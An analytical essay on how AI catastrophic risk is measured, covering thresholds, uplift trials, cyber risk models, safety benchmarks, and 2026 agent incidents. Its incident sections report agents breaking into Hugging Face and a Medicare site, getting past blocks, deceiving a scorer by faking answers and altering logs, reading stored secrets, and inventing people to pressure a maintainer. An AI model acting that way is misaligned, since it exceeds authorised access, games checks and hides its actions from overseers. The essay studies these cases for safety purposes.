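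In February 2026, OpenAI treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

OpenAI therefore went from its first High to its first Critical in about seven months, but that interval doesn't measure how fast the danger is growing. February is when OpenAI stopped being confident that its models were below High, and they may have reached High later. OpenAI also has no unit for the distance between High and Critical, so nobody can say whether seven months is fast.

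Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known kinds of weapon, but not the next, which concerns novel ones. If both judgements are right, the model's capability lies between the two thresholds, but we still don't know how much more likely an attack has become.

The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe a real concern without quantifying it. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Two careful assessors with the same test results could disagree about whether a 50% increase in an amateur's chance of success is meaningful.

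### What a precautionary finding measures

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests treating a safety framework as a measurement model, which social scientists use to estimate something they can't observe from things they can. For example, a court might use someone's criminal record to estimate the risk that they will reoffend. An AI developer uses a model's test results and deployment plans to estimate catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh asks whether the resulting classification tracks the true risk (validity) and whether different assessors would reach the same one (reliability).

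Kasirzadeh mainly examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which sorted models into numbered safety levels. The levels are ordinal, meaning that a model at level 3 is more dangerous than one at level 2, but the numbers don't show how much more.

Kasirzadeh doubted that the levels were valid. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model", such as thousands of deaths, so it left out indirect causes, such as an arms race that ends in war. The developer also assessed each model separately, although an attacker could combine several models that are each below the threshold. The testers who look for dangerous behaviour may be less inventive than real attackers, so a model that passes their tests may still be unsafe.

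Because the tests are weak, Kasirzadeh recommends more precaution, including putting models in higher levels even when their estimated risk is lower. This is sensible safety policy, but it makes the levels harder to interpret. For example, a developer might treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance that the model has done so. After crude tests, the developer puts the chance at 15% and adds safeguards. Better tests then lower the estimate to 5%, and the developer withdraws the finding, although the model hasn't changed. A precautionary finding therefore reflects the quality of the tests and the developer's caution as well as the model's ability. More models could be placed at a high level just because they had become too capable for the tests that used to rule it out.

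Even perfect knowledge of a model's abilities wouldn't be enough to estimate the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect factors outside the model, such as who might want to attack. Other industries usually estimate risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that this is awkward for AI because the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If it is, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a one-in-a-billion chance scores the same as a one-in-ten chance.

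### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help people do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a real laboratory with no teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous biological requests.

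The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Four of the participants with AI help (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

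So they also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. I would guess from this that the models helped a little.

Leading models were already outscoring experts on written questions about biological troubleshooting, but the novices got far less help from them than those scores might lead one to expect. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and a beginner may not recognise such errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness to novices is a reason to be careful with the forecasts described earlier, in which biosecurity specialists treated a high score on a troubleshooting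 test as one sign of much greater epidemic risk.

But the trial doesn't show that later models are equally unhelpful. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the best models have become much more capable since. Novices may also be getting better at using AI, and developers are building tools that could automate some laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

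The trial also tested only beginners, so it offers little evidence about how much a model would help trained biologists. On the other hand, the organisers simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Even a precise estimate of laboratory uplift would leave out how many people want to make a weapon and whether the police would stop them.

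### Multiplying attackers by attempts

Some researchers have tried to include those missing steps by borrowing from reactor risk assessment. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a non-profit. Their models have the form

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

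They first estimated each term for a world with little or no AI, using expert review and data on past attacks. They then estimated how each term would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task on a hacking benchmark. AI could attract new criminals, let each one attack more often, make attacks succeed more often, or help criminals do more damage.

Here is an example with invented numbers for ransomware attacks on small companies. The fourth column shows how far off each AI-assisted estimate could be. For instance, a factor of 3 for the 150 groups means the true number is probably between 50 and 450.

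| Term | Without AI | With AI | Could be off by a factor of | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 3 | 52% |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 80 | 2 | 21% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 21% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $72 million | 4.6 | |

If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in proportional terms, the logarithms of the factors combine like this:

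√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.53, and e^1.53 ≈ 4.6.

The loss with AI is therefore probably between $16 million and $330 million. The best estimate is 3.6 times the loss without AI, but the range doesn't quite rule out that AI makes no difference. Just over half of the uncertainty comes from the number of criminal groups. Testing the model mainly helps to estimate the chance of success, and even a test that removed all doubt about it would only reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 4.4.

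The number of groups dominates the uncertainty here because I gave it the widest range. In Murray and colleagues' nine models, no single term explained most of the uncertainty. But their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit.

Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios. The researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight, because collecting human estimates takes weeks or months. Where they could compare the two, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. For two scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI makes attackers less effective. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave overly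 narrow ranges. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show where experts disagree.

A critic of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, guessed that it would be better to ask experts directly about the outcome. The critic has a point, since small disagreements about each step can multiply into enormous ones, as they did for nuclear terrorism. But experts who give only a final number can't easily find out why they disagree. The critic also objected that cyberattacks and loss of control over AI are very different from nuclear accidents. The person who replied agreed about loss of control but was less sure about cyberattacks.

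I think cyberattacks are the most promising place to start, because criminals attack often enough for researchers to compare predicted losses with real ones. But victims often don't disclose attacks, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models built on old data quickly go out of date.

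*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for biological weapons, multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the casualties from each success. But it doesn't assign values to the number of attacks or the casualties, so it doesn't estimate expected deaths. It argues that a model that makes information much easier to get may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard.

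This is true in absolute terms, but the relative increase can be large. Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of getting the necessary information and a 1-in-1,000 chance of completing the physical work. If AI guarantees that the attacker gets the information, the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of deaths quadruples.

### The yardsticks move

Developers also change what a threshold means. Kasirzadeh worried in 2024 that Anthropic had left its higher safety levels undefined, so they could keep changing. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the new version drops that pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore respond differently to the same test results before and after the rewrite.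 Because the risk depends on that response as well as on the model's abilities, comparing findings across the two versions is a poor way to judge whether the risk has grown.

Other measures are designed to have a baseline that changes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft gives each jailbreak separate scores from 0 to 3 for how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

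The score for gained ability is relative to what attackers can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028 if freely available models could do the same things. This is reasonable for an engineer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one is of little use if attackers have an equally good alternative. But anyone using the average score to track danger would see an improvement even though attackers had become more capable.

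Developers who judge a model only by the risk it adds to a baseline have a similar problem. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the previous one and accepts up to a 20% increase in risk. After ten models, the risk could be about six times its original level (1.2^10), even though every model passed the test.

When a measurement method changes, old and new results can still be made comparable with effort. UNEP could recalculate its old emissions gap using its new method, and developers can run new tests on old models if they have kept them. Outsiders can't do this if they don't know what the test is. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government does not plan to publish details of its framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models. The column defends the secrecy because it may help keep offensive and defensive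 capabilities private. But the secrecy also means the public won't know if officials quietly lower the standard.

### Safety scores that track ability

Thresholds measure danger, so a field also needs measures of safety to know whether its work is succeeding. Researchers have written many safety benchmarks, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that some of them actually measured general ability. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They scored each model's capability using the weighted combination of results that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the total variation. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety.

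The table shows some of the correlations, with higher benchmark scores meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
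| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. But its scores can't show whether safety researchers achieved anything that ordinary progress wouldn't have. The negative correlations are more worrying, because on those benchmarks the more capable models did worse. Whether more capable models looked safer in 2024 therefore depended on the benchmark. Those models are now old, and the correlations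 may have changed.

Some later benchmarks test safeguards more directly. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains more than 1,000 expert-written prompts that seek harmful help from a model, each paired with a similar but harmless request. It reports both how much harmful help a model gives and how often it refuses the harmless requests, so a developer can't do well on both measures by making a model refuse everything.

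Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a broader tracker in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without properly doing the task. The rate was less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are hard to attribute to general ability alone, so developers can probably learn something from them.

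Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result on the tracker. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Even 2.3% may not be reassuring, because an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets may resist every attack, but Gray Swan also found that models became more likely to help with chemical and biological misuse when attackers persisted.

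Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them more credible than a developer's own tests. But the tracker still measures how often models fail in set situations. The model with the lowest rate of reward hacking could also be the most capable of causing a catastrophe when it misbehaves. A fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models have learned to hide it, as METR noted about GPT-5.6 Sol.

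### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risk, grades companies instead of models. In December 2025 it gave OpenAI and Anthropic a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). Eight experts used public documents and a company survey to grade the companies on 35 indicators. The institute concluded that no company had a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

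The grades mostly describe practices, such as whether a company assesses risks and shares information about them. As with the pandemic preparedness scores, a company can improve its grade by publishing a better policy, even if its staff don't follow it. The grades also don't adjust for how dangerous a company's models are, so a careful company with a very capable model could pose more risk than a careless one with a weak model.

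Seven months after OpenAI tied for the top grade, its agents broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, the United States and Britain had the highest preparedness scores and then did badly in the pandemic. But one incident is much weaker evidence than deaths in nearly 200 countries. OpenAI also had some of the most capable agents, and a less open company might have kept quiet about a similar failure. To test whether companies with better grades do less harm, researchers would need data on many incidents and a way to adjust for how capable and widely used each company's models are.

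### Thresholds and safety scores on the four tests

Researchers can check some of what they infer from cyber thresholds against ordinary cybercrime, but thresholds for biological weapons are harder to check. Trials like Hong and colleagues' can show whether a high test score leads to better laboratory work, but researchers have no series of AI-assisted attacks to check the later steps against. The Gray Swan scores come from failures that are easy to produce and count, though nobody has shown that models that cheat less on small tasks are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

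Murray and colleagues have made progress by writing down a causal model for cyberattacks, but most of its AI-related numbers are guesses by experts or by a language model imitating them. Reactor engineers can test a generator a thousand times, but before an AI model is released, nobody can test how many new criminals it will attract. Researchers might be able to estimate that number after the release.

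The relationship between these measures and harm also changes as attackers adapt, novices learn to use AI models, and developers rewrite their policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that laboratory automation could turn some physical barriers into information problems, which AI is better at solving. Biological risk models would then be out of date when people most needed them.

Both models and developers can react to measurement. A model may detect that it is being tested. A developer usually writes its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them, which gives it an obvious reason to find that the model falls below them. Developers don't always do so. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though it then had to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities.

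## What can AI incident reports show?

AI systems often cause harms short of catastrophe, and several organisations keep lists of these harms. The lists are the closest thing AI safety has to outcome data. In 2026 they grew to include cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, got into other organisations' computers without permission.

### What the databases count

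The best-known list is the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The database's *Government of Australia* page lists an OpenAI agent's entry into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics site as incident 1707, with five reports, so the numbering had passed 1,700 by the autumn of 2026. The page also lists a phishing campaign in which criminals reportedly used AI to pose as Australian welfare agencies. Each case counts as one incident, although the phishing campaign involved people misusing AI and the Medicare case involved an agent doing something nobody had asked for.

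The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker based on the same database, so its totals are not an independent check on the number of incidents. The tracker adds severity ratings, using a language model to read the reports and rate the harm in 13 categories, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The ratings leave out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that any trends need further checking.

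The OECD's AI incident monitor collects cases from the news automatically. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused harm. AI writes the summaries, and the OECD tells readers not to treat them as its official views. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), covers intrusions at three organisations, so an analyst could count it as one incident or three.

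Narrower lists have much smaller totals. The technology news site ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. It also reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. Those cases alone outnumber the database's entries, unless all 53 count as a single incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It uses a definition that includes near misses. More than a year later, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) found no standards for reporting or analysing incidents.

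### When twice as many reports is good news

Even with a perfect definition of an incident, a raw count would be hard to interpret. If a database received 100 reports one year and 200 the next, while people used AI five times as much, reports per use would have fallen by 60%.

The share of incidents that anyone detects may have changed too. The true rate is

incidents per use = reports ÷ (share detected × amount of use).

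If AI use grows fivefold in a year while incident reports rise from 100 to 200, the number of incidents per use could have fallen or risen, depending on what share of incidents people detected. If they detected 20% in the first year and 40% in the second, there were 500 incidents each year, and the rate fell by 80%. If they detected 40% in the first year and 10% in the second, incidents rose from 250 to 2,000, and the rate rose by 60%.

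A falling rate is also only partly reassuring about catastrophes. In the version where detection improved, each use became much safer, but there were still 500 incidents a year. If any of them could become a disaster, the total matters more than the rate. Airline passengers care about crashes per flight because each takes only a few flights, but a single AI catastrophe could harm people who had never used the system.

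### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a count of incidents along with the number of runs it covers. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

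Ten out of 122 runs is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. The rate differed greatly between models. The ten runs included nine of the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 by the other five models combined.

The interval is probably too narrow as well, because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but traced most of them to a sustained effort by one agent.

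None of these figures is a rate for the AI products that people normally use. AISI had switched off the filters that block cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. The agents' task was to break into something, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

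Incident rates depend heavily on which test runs and events are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. That is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. A difference between developers can't explain the gap, because Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions, and most of Anthropic's tests were presumably less likely to lead an agent to a real target. The two rates therefore don't show that the danger differed by a factor of almost 2,000.

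### Who noticed, and when

In three cases that became public between July and September 2026, developers' agents reached outside systems during tests.

| Affected organisation | When it happened | When the developer realised | When the organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics site | 18 June | August | 10 September or later |
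| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be solving hacking problems in a closed environment, but some attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting faked answers.

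Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was responsible for the intrusion, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

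Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff who looked into the June alert decided the evaluation could continue.

In the Medicare case, an agent looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test got past repeated blocks and reached non-public files, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company discovered the intrusion in August while looking for misaligned behaviour. It emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. On 16 September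 OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour, but the Medicare case wasn't among them. The company's framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track, for security reasons. An investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Anthropic's models were playing hacking games in which the target was meant to be fictional. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it enabled. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found all three cases within two days. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

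Of the five organisations in these cases, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself. A count of such incidents on 30 June would have omitted the Medicare case and at least one of Anthropic's, although both had already happened. Reports surged from July, mostly because developers had started searching their old records. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta has since disclosed an incident and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

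### Why the reporting rules missed them

Several governments already require developers to report serious AI incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public nevertheless learned of these cases from voluntary disclosures and independent research.

California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official from that office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, but excludes safety evaluations, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reports that the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour, but only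 outside an evaluation. Lawmakers had weakened an earlier provision on hacking so that it applied only when someone was physically harmed, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time also covered incidents that only risked causing serious harm.

As a result, California could truthfully record no critical incidents in a year when agents had broken into several organisations. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, so a count of zero could mean that companies had ignored the law.

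OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI objects that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood investigate, but only up to 13 July, and the two groups agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's failure to stop them.

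GovAI recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and making it easier to trace an agent to its operator. With these changes, mandatory reports would have covered most of the 2026 cases once the developers involved knew about them, but the changes wouldn't have made OpenAI notice the Medicare intrusion in June.

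Incidents involving open models are harder to track because developers can't watch what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang want companies that adapt and deploy models to have reporting duties too.

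### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers later drew these ratios as a pyramid. If accidents of every size have the same causes, reducing the small ones at the bottom should also reduce the serious ones at the top, and managers can measure progress without waiting for fatal accidents.

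Critics point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that minor injuries and disasters often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before 2005, when a tower overfilled with petrol and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistakenly treated low injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

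Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that badly configured tests cause 1,000 incidents a year, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a disaster. Agents that deliberately evade their overseers cause another ten incidents a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. Each source contributes 0.01 expected disasters a year. If developers then prevent 90% of the configuration incidents, total incidents fall 89%, from 1,010 to 110 a year, but expected disasters fall only 45%, from 0.02 to 0.011.

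Aviation has made better use of small events by studying each one closely. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines had no good way to learn of the danger. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, so that people could report near misses confidentially and largely without fear of punishment. *AI Incident Reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes claims that the system drastically reduced the death rate in American aviation. Aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving too, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

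NASA warns against using voluntary aviation incident reports to infer how common a problem is. The aviation industry measures safety with separate counts of crashes and flights. AI policymakers could copy the reporting system and learn a lot about how AI agents fail, but still have no measure of whether the risk of catastrophe was falling.

### Are these precursors of losing control?

To escape human control, an AI system would have to act outside its instructions, gain access to useful resources, keep people from stopping it, and gain power that people couldn't take back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the first two and part of the third. OpenAI took a week to realise what they were doing, and the agents altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Axios reports that agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for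 a security monitoring tool. But people did stop the agents, and cheating on a test is very different from seeking lasting power.

Anthropic regards its three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its prompts had told the models that everything was a simulation. That reasonably describes how the cases began, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped once it decided that its target was real. This could indicate progress, but Anthropic cautions that three different situations are not a controlled comparison.

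The Medicare case is harder to blame on a hacking exercise, and a similar, smaller incident has happened in ordinary use. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a place in the class but had not approved either step. In both cases an agent got round an obstacle in a way nobody had authorised. If we eventually lose control because more capable agents do the same thing with higher stakes, these incidents are precursors, and the gym booking belongs near the bottom of a real incident pyramid.

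These incidents would be much poorer precursors of a system that behaved well until it could safely take over, because such a system would have no reason to break into a statistics site. After a near miss at a reactor, analysts can calculate the chance that the remaining failures needed for an accident would have followed. Nobody can do that for the Hugging Face incident, because it is unclear what those remaining failures were.

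### Feedback, or only the failures that show?

On an optimistic reading, the 2026 incidents supply the feedback that AI safety is said to lack. AISI learned that it had been too relaxed about internet access and is now building live monitoring. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round broken tools, a cause it can try to remove. If later models stop doing this in similar tests, developers will have learned something from trial and error, as engineers in other fields do.

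On a pessimistic reading, incident reports cover only the failures people can notice. AISI began its investigation because an agent's unusual network traffic set off an alert. An agent that hid its traffic better might not be in the report. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators as well as testers, and that scientists have no reliable way to limit this.

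Researchers could partly settle the matter by estimating how many incidents they miss. Suppose two teams search the same transcripts separately. One finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to catch about two thirds of incidents, which suggests a total of 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five were missed by both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Anthropic is arranging for METR to review its transcripts, which could make such a comparison possible.

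The estimate assumes that an incident one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If agents had disguised another 20 incidents well enough to fool both teams, the estimate would still be 30. The method would therefore work for incidents caused by carelessness, and for those that agents try to conceal with only occasional success. It does little to address the worry that nobody can safely sample the behaviour of a system powerful enough to take control.

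### Incident reports on the four tests

Incidents are smaller events than catastrophes, so they are most useful for checking other proxies. Researchers could test whether models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents per use, if developers disclosed how much people used each model. Researchers can't yet test how incidents relate to catastrophes, because there are no AI catastrophes to count, whereas Heinrich could count major injuries.

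Investigators can plausibly attribute the individual cases to causes such as impossible tasks, open internet access and rewards for cheating. They can test these explanations by changing one condition and running the agents again. But no one has a tested model of whether or how an accumulation of such failures would lead to a loss of control.

The link will also probably change over time. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real, and developers have since changed how they contain and monitor agents. An incident rate measured in July 2026 may describe models and safeguards no longer in use a year later.

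Both models and companies can change what they reveal when incidents are counted. The agents at OpenAI altered their logs to satisfy a scorer, and they might alter them to satisfy an investigator if training rewarded it. Companies also have reason to keep quiet. Attorneys general in California and Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI after its disclosures, while a developer that discloses nothing may face no questions. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Without such protection, reports could fall from one year to the next only because fewer companies came forward.
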